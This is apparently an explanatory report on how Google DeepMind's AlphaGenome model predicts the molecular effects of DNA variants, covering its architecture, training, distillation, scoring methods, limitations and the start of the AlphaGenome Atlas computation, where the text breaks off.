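# AlphaGenome and AlphaGenome Atlas: how Google DeepMind's genome tools work and what the evidence shows

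## Google's genome tools and the problem they address

AlphaGenome is a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts which genes in it are active, how strongly, and in which tissues. Researchers mainly use it to estimate the effects of changing a letter. AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of the model's predictions for every possible single-letter change in the human genome. Google's post *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 11 November 2026) announced a successor model aimed at particular human cell types. A second Google post, *How genome mapping can help researchers better understand disease* (Lanquist, 17 November 2026), presented the two existing tools in the "Ask a Scientist" series, with a Google DeepMind research scientist explaining their potential.

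The project began in 2019, according to The New York Times (2026). Outside researchers first got access on 25 June 2025, when Avsec and Latysheva (2025) announced a preview in *AlphaGenome* that let scientists doing non-commercial work send DNA sequences to the model over the internet and get predictions back. On 28 January 2026, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) published the full scientific account in *Nature* as *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. Google DeepMind released the model's weights at the same time. These are the trained numbers that let other people run the model on their own machines. By then, according to DeepMind figures in SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026), more than 3,000 scientists had used the online service, which was handling about a million requests a day. Google DeepMind introduced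 the database on 8 September 2026 in *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026).

### From DNA to protein

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, and more than 99% are the same in all people, according to MedlinePlus' *Cells and DNA*, a guide from the US National Library of Medicine. The chain has two strands, with A always facing T and C always facing G, so geneticists use "letter", "base" and "base pair" almost interchangeably when they give lengths.

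A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies to make something, usually a protein. Humans have about 20,000 to 25,000 genes. The shortest are a few hundred DNA letters long, and the longest are more than 2 million. Every person has two copies of each gene, one from each parent.

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and MedlinePlus' *How Genes Work* describes two main steps in making one. In transcription, the cell copies the gene into RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that can leave the cell's nucleus. In translation, a molecular machine called the ribosome moves along the RNA three letters at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, usually stands for one of 20 amino acids, and the ribosome links these into a protein until it reaches a codon that means "stop". Splicing happens between the two steps. The cell cuts stretches called introns out of the new RNA and joins the remaining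 pieces, called exons, at points called splice sites.

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA. A liver cell differs from a brain cell because it has different genes switched on, and most of this switching happens at transcription, when the cell copies a gene. Proteins called transcription factors raise or lower the rate of copying by attaching to specific short DNA sequences called motifs. They have trouble reaching DNA that is wound tightly around histones, the proteins that package it in the nucleus. The openness of a stretch of DNA is called chromatin accessibility, and it varies between cell types.

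Most of the sequences that control genes lie in non-coding DNA, which does not code for proteins. Google DeepMind says non-coding DNA makes up 98% of the genome, while MedlinePlus says 99%. Scientists once dismissed it as "junk", and some of it may well have no function, but MedlinePlus' *What is noncoding DNA?* lists several kinds of control element in it. Promoters sit just ahead of a gene and give the copying machinery a place to attach. Enhancers raise a gene's activity and silencers lower it, and both can lie on either side of the gene, sometimes far from it. Insulators can stop an enhancer from acting on a gene. Biologists have no complete list of these elements and do not know which genes many of them control.

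### How one letter causes harm

Sickle cell anaemia is a well-known example of a disease caused by a variant that alters a protein. A variant is any difference between a person's DNA and the reference genome, the standard sequence used for comparison. In the gene for one part of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, a T in place of an A changes the codon GAG to GTG. The ribosome then adds the amino acid valine instead of glutamic acid, and the altered haemoglobin sticks together and bends red blood cells out of shape. Many changes inside genes are harmless, partly because several codons can stand for the same amino acid.

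A variant can also break splicing. The cell may skip a whole exon if the variant destroys a splice site, or keep a piece of RNA it should have removed if the variant creates a false one. Avsec and Latysheva name spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis among the diseases that splicing errors can cause. People with spinal muscular atrophy, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, lack a working copy of a gene called *SMN1*. They have a near-duplicate, *SMN2*, that could replace it. But *SMN2* has a T at one position where *SMN1* has a C, so the cell leaves an exon out of most of the RNA and produces an unstable protein. Both codons stand for the same amino acid, so someone who checked only the protein code would conclude that the change was harmless.

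A variant in an enhancer leaves the protein intact but changes how much of it cells make, or where in the body they make it. The gene *SHH* guides limb growth in the embryo, and the enhancer that switches it on in the limbs lies almost a million DNA letters away. Single-letter changes in that enhancer can activate *SHH* on the wrong side of the developing hand, which gives the child extra fingers. Cancers can arise in a similar way. In some patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of white blood cells, small insertions of DNA create a new binding site for a transcription factor called MYB. The site activates the cancer-promoting gene *TAL1*, which is 7,500 letters away in a case that Avsec and colleagues examined.

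Some of these mechanisms are much easier for a geneticist to spot than others. A one-page table shows which amino acid a changed codon encodes, although the effect of that amino acid on the protein is harder to determine. There is no such table for enhancers, because the effect of changing a letter there depends on the surrounding letters, the gene the enhancer controls and the transcription factors present in the cell.

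### Nine billion variants

The letter at each of the genome's 3 billion positions could be replaced by any of three others, which gives about 9 billion possible single-nucleotide variants. Google DeepMind calls testing each one in the laboratory "practically impossible". At a million variants a year, it would take 9,000 years. A variant can affect the brain without affecting the liver, so a full survey would have to repeat the tests in many cell types. It would also have to cover insertions, deletions and combinations of variants.

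Laboratories can test thousands of variants at once. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers make many short pieces of DNA, attach each to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, and put them all into cells. But Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues point out in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that these pieces are outside their normal place in the genome and lack the packing that surrounds them there. Editing the genome inside living cells avoids that problem, but researchers can do it only at a limited number of sites and in cell types that grow well in a dish.

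A typical person's genome differs from the reference genome at four to five million positions, and almost all of those differences are harmless. A team looking for the cause of one patient's rare disease can discard most of them, for instance because they are common in healthy people. The team may still have thousands of candidates left and can test only a few experimentally.

### Why association studies find regions and not causes

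Geneticists can also learn from the variation that already exists among people. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, compares the DNA of many people, often hundreds of thousands, and looks for variants that are more common in those with a given disease or trait. These studies have linked many places in the genome to disease, most of them in non-coding DNA, but they usually identify a region rather than a specific variant.

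When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, the two copies of each chromosome swap material at only a few points, so a child inherits long unbroken stretches of DNA. Variants that sit close together therefore stay together for many generations, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. If one variant raises the risk of heart disease and forty harmless ones nearby almost always accompany it, all forty-one will be more common in patients, and a genetic study of the disease will give nearly the same result for each. The result also doesn't show which gene is involved, because the variant may lie in an enhancer, which can skip over the nearest gene and act on one further away.

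Expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs) supply part of the missing information by linking a variant to a gene, a tissue and an increase or decrease in the gene's activity. To find them, researchers measure RNA in tissue samples from many donors and look for variants associated with higher or lower activity of a gene. The best-known collection comes from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), and Avsec and colleagues used its data from 49 tissues. If the same variant appears to drive both an eQTL and a disease association, the gene may be involved in the disease. It can still be hard to tell which variant is responsible, because a harmless variant that is usually inherited with the true cause will also be associated with the change in activity.

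Researchers try to separate them with a statistical method called fine-mapping, which analyzes all the variants in a region together and gives each a probability of being a cause, known as the posterior inclusion probability. For example, if a region has one cause, its four variants might receive probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. The first three add up to 0.96, so they form a "95% credible set", the smallest group that contains the cause with at least 95% probability. Fine-mapping works best when the variants sometimes occur separately. If two variants always occur together in the people studied, the data cannot be used to tell which one is the cause, and adding more people with the same pattern does not help.

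Gayoso and colleagues also note that studies based on eQTLs and related QTLs lack the statistical power to reveal much about rare variants, because too few people carry any one of them. These studies mostly cover the few tissues that researchers can easily sample. Partly for these reasons, many GWAS regions have no matching eQTL.

A model that predicts from sequence alone can score each of the forty-one neighbours separately, because it does not rely on data about which people inherited which variants. It can also score a variant found in only one family as easily as a common one. AlphaGenome can therefore narrow the list of variants that might cause a disease, but it predicts molecular effects, and a change in a gene's activity may or may not lead to disease. Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, told Scientific American that predicting how disease follows from the genome is "an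 extremely hard problem" that AlphaGenome does not solve.

Fine-mapping also provides the answers for testing AlphaGenome. Avsec and colleagues treat fine-mapped eQTLs as the truth when they measure the model's accuracy, but fine-mapping only estimates the probability that a variant is the cause. Among variants with a 90% probability, about one in ten will be labeled wrongly, so even a perfect model would fall short of a perfect score.

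### How researchers score the predictions

Most tests of these tools ask for a ranking. The model gives every variant a score, and researchers check whether the truly harmful ones come out near the top. Take ten variants, three of them harmful, in the order of a model's scores:

| Rank by score | Truth | Precision if the cut-off falls here | Recall if the cut-off falls here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 1.00 | 0.33 |
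| 2 | harmless | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 6 | harmful | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged variants that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful variants that are flagged. Flagging the top four variants catches two of the three harmful ones, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 2/4, or 0.50. Flagging more variants raises recall but usually lowers precision.

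The area under the precision-recall curve, or auPRC, summarizes the table in one number. A common method is to average the precision at each row where a harmful variant appears, which gives (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of a large set scores about the share of its variants that are harmful.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or auROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful variant ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the harmful variant ranks higher in 17 of them, so the auROC is 0.81. Random guessing gives 0.5.

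The auROC and auPRC diverge when harmful variants are rare, as they normally are in a genome. Suppose each harmless variant in the table were replaced with ten that have nearly the same score, so that 3 of 73 variants were harmful. The auROC would still be 0.81, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs would not change. The auPRC would drop from 0.72 to 0.42, because the second harmful variant would now rank twelfth and the third thirty-third. The auPRC better reflects the cost to someone who must pay for an experiment on each flagged variant. Because it depends on the share of harmful variants, comparing auPRCs from test sets with different shares is not very informative.

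Other tests compare predicted amounts with measured ones, such as the change in a gene's activity, and report a correlation between −1 and 1. Pearson's *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line, while Spearman's *ρ* uses only their order. Suppose four variants raise a gene's activity by 1, 2, 3 and 10 units and a model predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The order is perfect, so *ρ* is 1, and *r* is 0.89. Both are high even though every prediction is at least ten times too small, because neither measures whether predictions are the right size.

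Some variants raise a gene's activity and others lower it. A model that gets every direction right can show a respectable correlation even if it gets the sizes of the effects badly wrong. Avsec and colleagues therefore also report correlations on absolute values, which ignore the plus and minus signs and so test size alone. To test direction alone, they use the auROC to measure how well the model separates "up" from "down", rather than "harmful" from "harmless".

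### Earlier tools

Geneticists had programs for ranking variants long before AlphaGenome. CADD (Combined Annotation Dependent Depletion) dates from 2014 and can score any single-letter change, coding or non-coding. Its developers trained it to distinguish simulated variants from real ones that arose in human ancestors after the split from chimpanzees and survived. The simulated group should contain more harmful changes because natural selection never had the chance to remove them. CADD combines many existing annotations of the genome, such as how little a position has changed between species, into a single score. That score doesn't indicate which gene a variant affects, in which tissue, or by what mechanism.

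SpliceAI, which the sequencing company Illumina published in 2019, uses the DNA sequence to estimate how likely the cell is to use each letter as a splice site. Its input covers about 10,000 letters, so it can miss the influence of more distant DNA. Avsec and colleagues note that it also leaves out which splice sites the cell joins together and how nearby sites compete. It does not predict gene activity.

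Enformer, from 2021, was DeepMind's first attempt at the wider problem and the direct predecessor of AlphaGenome. It is a sequence-to-function model, which takes DNA as input and predicts the results of laboratory measurements along it. Enformer takes in about 200,000 letters, enough to include many distant enhancers. To cover that much DNA, it predicts only one value for every 128 letters. Most splice sites depend on a pair of letters, so a value averaged over 128 cannot show where the cut falls.

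DeepMind released AlphaMissense in 2023, and Google (2025) describes it as a model for variants in protein-coding regions. It predicts how likely a change to a single amino acid is to cause disease. It does not cover non-coding DNA or the decisive single-letter change in *SMN2*, which leaves the amino acid the same.

Borzoi, a model from Google's sister company Calico, takes in about 500,000 DNA letters and gives one value for every 32. It predicts how much RNA a cell makes from each part of a gene, which reflects splicing only indirectly. Avsec and colleagues write that general models of this kind can lag behind specialised ones on tasks such as splicing, and that some do not predict how DNA folds in three dimensions. The specialised models include Pangolin for splicing, ChromBPNet for chromatin accessibility and Orca for folding, and each does little outside its own field.

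Limited computing power explains much of this pattern. A model needs far more memory to take in a long sequence and predict a value for every letter than to do only one of the two, so developers had to choose between long inputs and detailed predictions. AlphaGenome's developers wanted a single model that could take in a million letters and make predictions as fine as one letter.

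## How AlphaGenome predicts the effect of a DNA change

Some people have a C at a position on chromosome 22 where the reference genome has an A. This variant is called rs9610445. People with the C tend to make less RNA from the gene *APOL4* in the sigmoid colon, the last part of the large intestine before the rectum. Avsec and colleagues use the variant as a worked example, and AlphaGenome processes it the same way as any other.

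### What goes in and what comes out

The model's "million letters" are exactly 1,048,576, or 2²⁰. In Google DeepMind's sample code for the model, the input runs from position 35,677,410 to 36,725,986 of chromosome 22, with the variant rs9610445 in the middle. The software turns each letter into four numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0, so that A becomes 1,0,0,0 and C becomes 0,1,0,0. The only other input is a label for the species, human or mouse. The user doesn't have to specify a tissue, because the model can predict for every tissue it covers at once.

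Avsec and colleagues chose a million letters because most known enhancers lie within that distance of their genes. Of 471 enhancer–gene pairs that other researchers had confirmed by experiment, 465 would fit within that length.

The output is a set of genome tracks. A track is a series of values along the DNA, as a particular experiment would measure them in a particular tissue or cell type. There are 5,930 tracks for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse DNA, of 11 types:

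| Output type | What it describes | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Letters per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | Amount of RNA from each position | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| CAGE | Where RNA copies begin | 546 | 188 | 1 |
| PRO-cap | Where the cell is starting new RNA copies | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| DNase-seq | Chromatin accessibility, from an enzyme that cuts open DNA | 305 | 67 | 1 |
| ATAC-seq | Chromatin accessibility, from an enzyme that inserts DNA into open stretches | 167 | 18 | 1 |
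| Splice sites | Whether a letter is a splice site, and of which kind | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | How often the cell uses each site | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | Which sites the cell joins, and how often | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Histone modifications | Chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
| Transcription factor binding | Where a given transcription factor attaches | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
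| Contact maps | Which stretches of DNA touch when it folds | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |

AlphaGenome makes predictions only for a fixed list of tissues and cell types, so someone studying a cell type that isn't on the list has to use the closest match. For the leukaemia mutations near *TAL1*, Avsec and colleagues used common myeloid progenitors, a type of blood-forming cell, as the closest available match to the cell in which the cancer starts.

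### Finding patterns near and far

AlphaGenome is a neural network with about 450 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its design follows the U-Net, which came from medical image analysis. A U-Net has an encoder that compresses the input step by step and a decoder that expands it again.

The encoder consists mainly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small set of weights along the DNA and gives a high value wherever the letters fit a certain pattern. The first convolutions in AlphaGenome span 15 letters, which is long enough for many transcription factor motifs. After each stage, the network keeps only the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the sequence's length. Seven halvings reduce 1,048,576 positions to 8,192. Each remaining position represents 128 letters as a list of 1,536 numbers.

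Convolutions work well for local patterns but poorly for a link between a gene and an enhancer 300,000 letters away. For those, AlphaGenome has a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies large language models. In each of its nine layers, every position collects information from all the others, in proportion to a weight:

weight(*i*, *j*) ∝ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √128 + *b*ᵢⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of 128 numbers that the network computes from positions *i* and *j*. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is large, position *i* takes a lot of information from position *j*, however far apart they are. The network also squeezes the whole exponent into the range from −5 to 5, which keeps a single pair from dominating. The network compresses the sequence first because comparing 8,192 positions involves about 67 million pairs,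 while comparing about a million separate letters would involve over a trillion.

The term *b*ᵢⱼ comes from a grid of 512 by 512 cells within the network. Each cell describes a pair of DNA stretches, each 2,048 letters long. AlphaGenome predicts contact maps from this grid, since a contact map is a table of pairs. The network updates the grid before every second transformer layer, so the grid's descriptions of pairs also influence which positions exchange information.

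The decoder then doubles the number of positions seven times, until each position again represents a single letter. A summary of 128 letters no longer shows exactly where a splice site lies, so the encoder saves its results at every stage, and the decoder adds them back when it reaches the same level of detail.

Before the final step, AlphaGenome has a list of numbers describing each position in the DNA. For most output types, the final step is little more than a weighted sum of that list. The colon and liver RNA tracks, for example, use the same numbers with different weights.

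### Predicting which exons the cell joins

Every intron starts at a splice site called the donor and ends at one called the acceptor. AlphaGenome predicts how likely each DNA letter is to be a donor or an acceptor. It also predicts each site's usage, which Avsec and Latysheva define as the share of RNA fragments covering the site in which the cell used it rather than skipped it.

Neither number shows which donor the cell joins to which acceptor, so AlphaGenome predicts this separately. It takes the lists of numbers at a donor and an acceptor, adjusts them for the tissue and the distance between the sites, and multiplies them in the same way as *q* and *k* above. The result is a predicted count of RNA fragments that span the junction. If the prediction is 90 fragments that join a donor to the next exon and 10 that join it to the exon after that, this would mean the cell skips the middle exon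 about 10% of the time.

A four-letter deletion in the gene *DLG1* makes cells in an artery of the lower leg skip an exon. Avsec and colleagues found that AlphaGenome predicted several effects consistent with this skipping: much lower usage of the exon's splice site, loss of the junctions on either side of the exon, a new junction that bypasses it, and less RNA from the exon itself. An older splicing model that scores only splice sites would have detected disrupted splicing, but would not have predicted that the cell would join the two neighbouring exons.

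### Training on experiments

The training data came from large public projects. ENCODE, which catalogues the working parts of the genome, supplied most of the chromatin measurements and some of the RNA data. GTEx supplied RNA data from donated human tissues, FANTOM5 supplied the starting points of RNA copies, and the 4D Nucleome project supplied the contact maps. Avsec and Latysheva discarded experiments that failed quality checks, and for the ENCODE data they chose cells not treated with a drug or other stimulus. They then averaged the results of experiments that used the same method on the same tissue. For example, the GTEx track for the sigmoid colon is an average over all the donors whose samples passed the checks.

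The developers always paired these measurements with DNA from the reference genome. The training data did not include comparisons of RNA between people whose DNA differs at one letter. The model learned what a motif does from the many places in the genome where the motif is present or absent. Predicting the effect of a variant is therefore an extrapolation, and good predictions along the reference genome do not guarantee good predictions for variants.

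Training had two stages. In the first, pretraining, the computer repeatedly predicted the tracks for windows of a million letters and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error between the predictions and the measurements. For most tracks, this error covered both the total signal in each eighth of the window and how the signal was spread across positions. The computer also shifted each window at random by up to 1,024 letters and used the opposite strand half the time. At single-letter detail, a window was too large for one processor core, so eight cores each processed an eighth of it. A full run of 15,000 steps took about four hours on 512 cores.

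Avsec and Latysheva first trained four models to test how well the method works on DNA not used in training. They divided the genome into eight sections. Each model trained on six sections, with one of the remaining two used for tuning and the other for the final test. The held-out sections differed between models. Because the windows are so long, a test window could overlap a training window from the next section, so they removed all such cases.

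### Sixty-four teachers and one student

The developers then trained 64 more models, this time on the whole genome. Models that start from different random numbers make somewhat different mistakes, so the average of their predictions is usually better than any one model's. But running all 64 for each variant would take 64 times as much computing, so the developers trained one new model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the 64 teachers. This method is called distillation. Each of 64 graphics processors held a different teacher, and the student learned from all of them at once. Training the student took about three days. It has the same design as a teacher and scores a variant in less than a second on one Nvidia H100 processor.

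During distillation, the student also trains on randomly mutated DNA. The training program replaces 4% of the letters in each window, about 42,000, with random ones, and adds an average of one insertion, deletion or inversion of up to 20 letters. No laboratory has measured what these mutated sequences do. Pretraining needs such measurements, but distillation works without them because the student learns to match the teachers' predictions, and the teachers can make predictions for any sequence.

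The mutations matter because users mostly ask the model about altered DNA. Pretraining uses only the reference sequence, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for erratic predictions when one letter changes. Each teacher will make some erratic predictions, and these partly cancel out when the student learns from all 64. Without mutated sequences, the student would learn the teachers' combined predictions only for the reference genome.

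Avsec and colleagues checked this by distilling a model without the random mutations. Its auROC for predicting whether an eQTL raises or lowers a gene's activity was 0.06 lower, a drop slightly larger than AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi on the same task. Its scores on three other tests of variant prediction fell by only 0.01 to 0.015.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the teachers share. Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome underestimates the influence of very distant enhancers, and a student that accurately reproduces its teachers' predictions will do the same. Because the teachers were trained on the whole genome, their training data included the reference DNA around any variant the student scores. Tests on variants therefore don't measure performance on unfamiliar regions, whereas the four-model test did.

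### From two predictions to one score

To score a variant, the software runs the model twice, once with the reference letter (REF) and once with the alternative (ALT). Each run produces thousands of tracks, and most of their values are for positions far from anything the variant could affect. The software therefore compares the two runs only within a mask, a set of positions chosen to suit the type of measurement.

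For chromatin accessibility, the mask is a window of 501 letters centred on the variant. The software adds up the predicted signal in the window for each version and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

score = log₂((ALT + *p*) / (REF + *p*))

The small constant *p* prevents division by zero. Suppose *p* is 1 and the predicted signal in T cells adds up to 127 with the reference letter and 31 with the alternative. The score is log₂(32/128) = −2, meaning predicted accessibility falls to a quarter. Swapping the two values would give +2, because the logarithm gives a fall to a quarter and a fourfold rise scores of equal size.

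For RNA, the mask covers the gene's exons, wherever they lie in the input. The software averages the predicted RNA over those exons and again takes the log ratio, which gives a separate score for each gene and tissue. A variant in an enhancer can therefore receive a score for a gene hundreds of thousands of letters away.

The other types follow the same plan with some changes. Transcription factor binding uses 501 letters, and histone marks use 2,001 because some of them cover broad stretches of DNA. For contact maps the score is the average change, up or down, in the contacts of the 2,048-letter stretch that contains the variant. Splicing has three scores, each of them the largest change anywhere in the gene. Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* combines them into one:

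splicing score = change in splice site + change in usage + change in junction / 5

The first two changes cannot exceed 1, but the junction change is a log ratio that often reaches about 5, so dividing it by 5 puts the three on a similar scale. A variant with changes of 0.6, 0.5 and 3 would score 0.6 + 0.5 + 3/5 = 1.7. The score is never negative because it measures how much splicing changes, which has no obvious "up" or "down".

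The order of adding and taking the logarithm can change a variant's score. The accessibility score adds up the signal first and then takes the logarithm. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* also describes an option that takes log₂(value + 1) at each position and then adds the results. If the signal in a two-position window changes from 15 and 0 to 7 and 8, the total is 15 both times, so the usual score is 0. The alternative gives 4 for the reference and about 6.2 for the variant, a score of +2.2, because it also responds when the same amount of signal spreads across more positions.

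Insertions and deletions need an extra step because they shift every later position. The software lines up the two predictions, treats deleted letters as having no signal, and represents inserted letters by their highest value.

A log ratio also doesn't show how active the DNA was before the change. A rise from 1 to 4 and a rise from 1,000 to 4,000 give almost the same score, though the second is much more likely to matter to the cell. AlphaGenome therefore offers "active allele" scores too, which report the higher of the two signals instead of the ratio between them.

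This produces many numbers. The sample table in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* has 121,956 rows, and the first row gives one variant's effect on accessibility in T cells.

### Comparing a score with those of common variants

A raw score of 0.3 might be unusually high in one track and ordinary in another, because some experiments vary more than others. AlphaGenome therefore ranks each score against those of common variants. For the comparison, Avsec and Latysheva ran the model on 348,126 single-letter variants from chromosome 22, each with a frequency above 1% in at least one ancestry group. They chose common variants because natural selection tends to keep very harmful variants rare, so a common set should contain few large effects.

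The result is the quantile score. For scores that can be positive or negative, the formula is

quantile score = 2*r* − 1

where *r* is the share of common variants with a lower raw score in the same track. A variant that scores higher than 99.5% of them gets 2 × 0.995 − 1 = 0.99. One in the middle gets 0, and one near the very bottom gets −1. Scores without a sign, such as those for splicing, simply keep *r*, which runs from 0 to 1.

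Quantiles make it possible to compare an RNA score with an accessibility score, but they measure how unusual a predicted change is rather than how large it is. A tiny change can get an extreme quantile in a track where common variants have almost no effect. Any variant with a bigger predicted effect than all the common ones gets about 1 or −1, whether its effect is slightly bigger or ten times as big, and only the raw score shows the difference.

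The number of tracks also makes extreme scores easy to misinterpret. By definition, 1% of common variants fall in the most extreme 1% for any given track. If a variant has one score for each of the 5,930 human tracks, the average common variant is in the extreme 1% for about 59 of them. A researcher who searches the whole table for the most extreme quantile will therefore nearly always find something that looks striking. It is safer to decide in advance which tissue matters, or to look for several kinds of measurement that point to the same mechanism.

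AlphaGenome 2 reports only raw scores, according to Google DeepMind, so quantile scores are a feature of the original model.

### The result for *APOL4*

For rs9610445, AlphaGenome gives *APOL4* a raw score of −1.52 in the sigmoid colon. This log ratio corresponds to a fall of roughly two-thirds or more in the gene's RNA. The quantile score is −1.00, at the bottom of the range for common variants.

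Fine-mapping of GTEx data estimates the variant's effect at −0.709, in the same direction as the prediction. It also gives the variant a probability of about 0.9 or higher of being a cause of the difference in *APOL4* activity. The predicted and estimated effects are on different scales, so the twofold difference between them does not mean that the model overestimates the effect. Avsec and Latysheva expect the two numbers to agree only in sign and in how they rank variants.

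To find out why the model predicts a fall, Avsec and colleagues used in silico mutagenesis, which changes every letter in a stretch of DNA to each of the three alternatives and scores each change as a variant. They scored all 60 possible changes to the 20 letters around rs9610445. A letter's contribution is the average of its three scores with the sign reversed. If replacing a letter gives scores of −1.5, −1.2 and −0.9, the average is −1.2 and the letter contributes +1.2 to the gene's predicted activity. Letters that contribute a lot are often adjacent and form a known motif.

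The researchers analyzed the sequence with the A and then with the C. With the A, the important letters resembled a splice donor, the motif that marks the start of an intron. The C disrupts this motif. The cell then probably splices the RNA wrongly and ends up with less of it, so a variant that geneticists knew for its effect on gene activity may work through splicing. Earlier studies in people give this explanation some support, because they linked the same location to differences in splicing.

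The example shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence that the method works in general because Avsec and colleagues chose it as an illustration. Chromosome 22 was also one of the chromosomes the developers used to design the scoring method, while they kept others aside for the final tests. The training data included average RNA levels from the same GTEx colon samples. In silico mutagenesis explains only the model's prediction, so a laboratory would have to edit the letter in living cells to confirm that they behave as predicted.

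### Which design choices matter

Avsec and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one feature changed, a type of experiment called an ablation. They usually repeated the training four times with different random starting points to separate real differences from chance.

The researchers trained the model at levels of detail ranging from one value per DNA letter to one value per 128 letters. Single-letter training gave the best results overall, and coarser training clearly hurt predictions of splicing and ATAC-seq accessibility. Predictions of contact maps and histone marks hardly changed, as expected, because those measurements are already coarse. More surprisingly, results on the variant tests were also fairly insensitive to the level of detail, because variant scores often add up the signal over a whole gene or exon, which hides fine detail. The single-letter output that sets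 AlphaGenome apart from Borzoi thus seems to matter more for locating features exactly than for estimating how a variant changes a gene's total activity.

Versions of AlphaGenome trained on 32,000 DNA letters or fewer did worse than those trained on longer stretches, even when the researchers later gave them the full million. The standard model also got steadily worse as its input became shorter. But on short inputs it often did about as well as models trained specifically at that length, so a user who wants faster results can give it less DNA without needing a separate model. The software accepts only inputs of roughly 2,000, 16,000, 100,000, 500,000 or a million letters, according to Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*.

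The researchers compared students trained from 1, 4 or 64 teachers. A student with 64 teachers was about as good as the average of four separately trained models, and better on some tests, while using a quarter of the computation for each prediction. Even a student with one teacher beat ordinary pretrained models at some tasks, including predicting the direction of eQTL effects. Averaging across teachers cannot explain that gain, since this student had only one. The gain fits with the result on random mutations and suggests that a good part of the benefit of distillation comes from training on altered DNA.

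For the last set of ablations, the researchers let only one group of measurements shape the shared part of the network, for example only splicing or only accessibility. The full model usually did better, but its advantage depended on the task. Accessibility data alone were enough to predict variants that affect accessibility, while predictions for eQTLs improved with the complete set, which makes sense because a variant can change a gene's activity in several ways. Leaving out any one group usually did little harm, which suggests that the experiments partly measure the same thing. When the researchers added groups one at a time, predictions for variants improved most with RNA and accessibility data, and later additions helped less and less.

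### What the model does not predict

AlphaGenome does not predict disease, height, blood pressure or any other trait of a whole person. For rs9610445, it predicts that colon cells will make less RNA from *APOL4*, but not whether the carrier will notice. That depends on what the gene does, how much of its product the body needs, and on development and environment, none of which the model includes.

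AlphaGenome is also poorly suited to predicting the combined effect of all the variants in a person's genome. Its developers designed it to assess variants one at a time. Earlier models of this kind did badly at predicting how gene activity differs between individuals, and Google DeepMind says it has neither designed nor validated AlphaGenome for that purpose.

According to Avsec and colleagues, AlphaGenome also has difficulty predicting some molecular effects, including those of enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their gene, differences between tissues, and effects that appear only under certain conditions. The last are particularly difficult because the training data come from untreated cells. For example, a variant that matters only when an immune cell meets a virus may not show any effect in data from resting cells. The training data and tests also concentrate on protein-coding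 genes, so there is less reason to trust predictions for genes whose product is RNA, such as microRNAs.

AlphaGenome's scores come without a margin of error. Two variants can both score −1.52 even if the model's prediction is much more reliable for one than for the other, and the user can't tell from the output which prediction is more reliable.

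## How the Atlas was computed and how its impact score ranks variants

Until September 2026, a researcher who wanted AlphaGenome's prediction for a variant had to write code. *DeepMind全新基因组“图谱”绘制90亿个人类基因突变的影响* (文, 2026), a Chinese news article that quotes DeepMind product manager Dhavi Hariharan, reports that about 9,000 researchers had used the online service but that the coding put off some biologists. The service also prohibited evaluations of more than a million variants, which is why *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models*, a comparison of DNA models, includes AlphaGenome in only one of its tests.

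AlphaGenome Atlas replaces those requests with a lookup. Cheng, Taylor, Nicolaisen and colleagues (2026) described the method in a preprint, and Switzerland Omics (2026), a Swiss genomics organisation, published a detailed analysis of it.

### Running the model nine billion times

Cheng and colleagues scored all three possible single-letter changes at every position in the reference genome, which is in silico mutagenesis of the whole genome. The exact number of variants depends on how many letters of the reference are known. *Incorporating LLM Embeddings for Variation Across the Human Genome* (2025) reports that FAVOR, an older database, lists 8,812,917,339 variants, or three for each of about 2.94 billion letters.

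AlphaGenome needs up to a second per variant on one H100 processor. At one second each, 9 billion variants would take one processor about 285 years, or a thousand processors three and a half months. A reported 80-fold speed-up cut the total to about three and a half processor-years, if the one-second pace is the right baseline. Neighbouring variants can share one run of the reference sequence, but that saves at most half the work, so most of an 80-fold gain must come from other changes.

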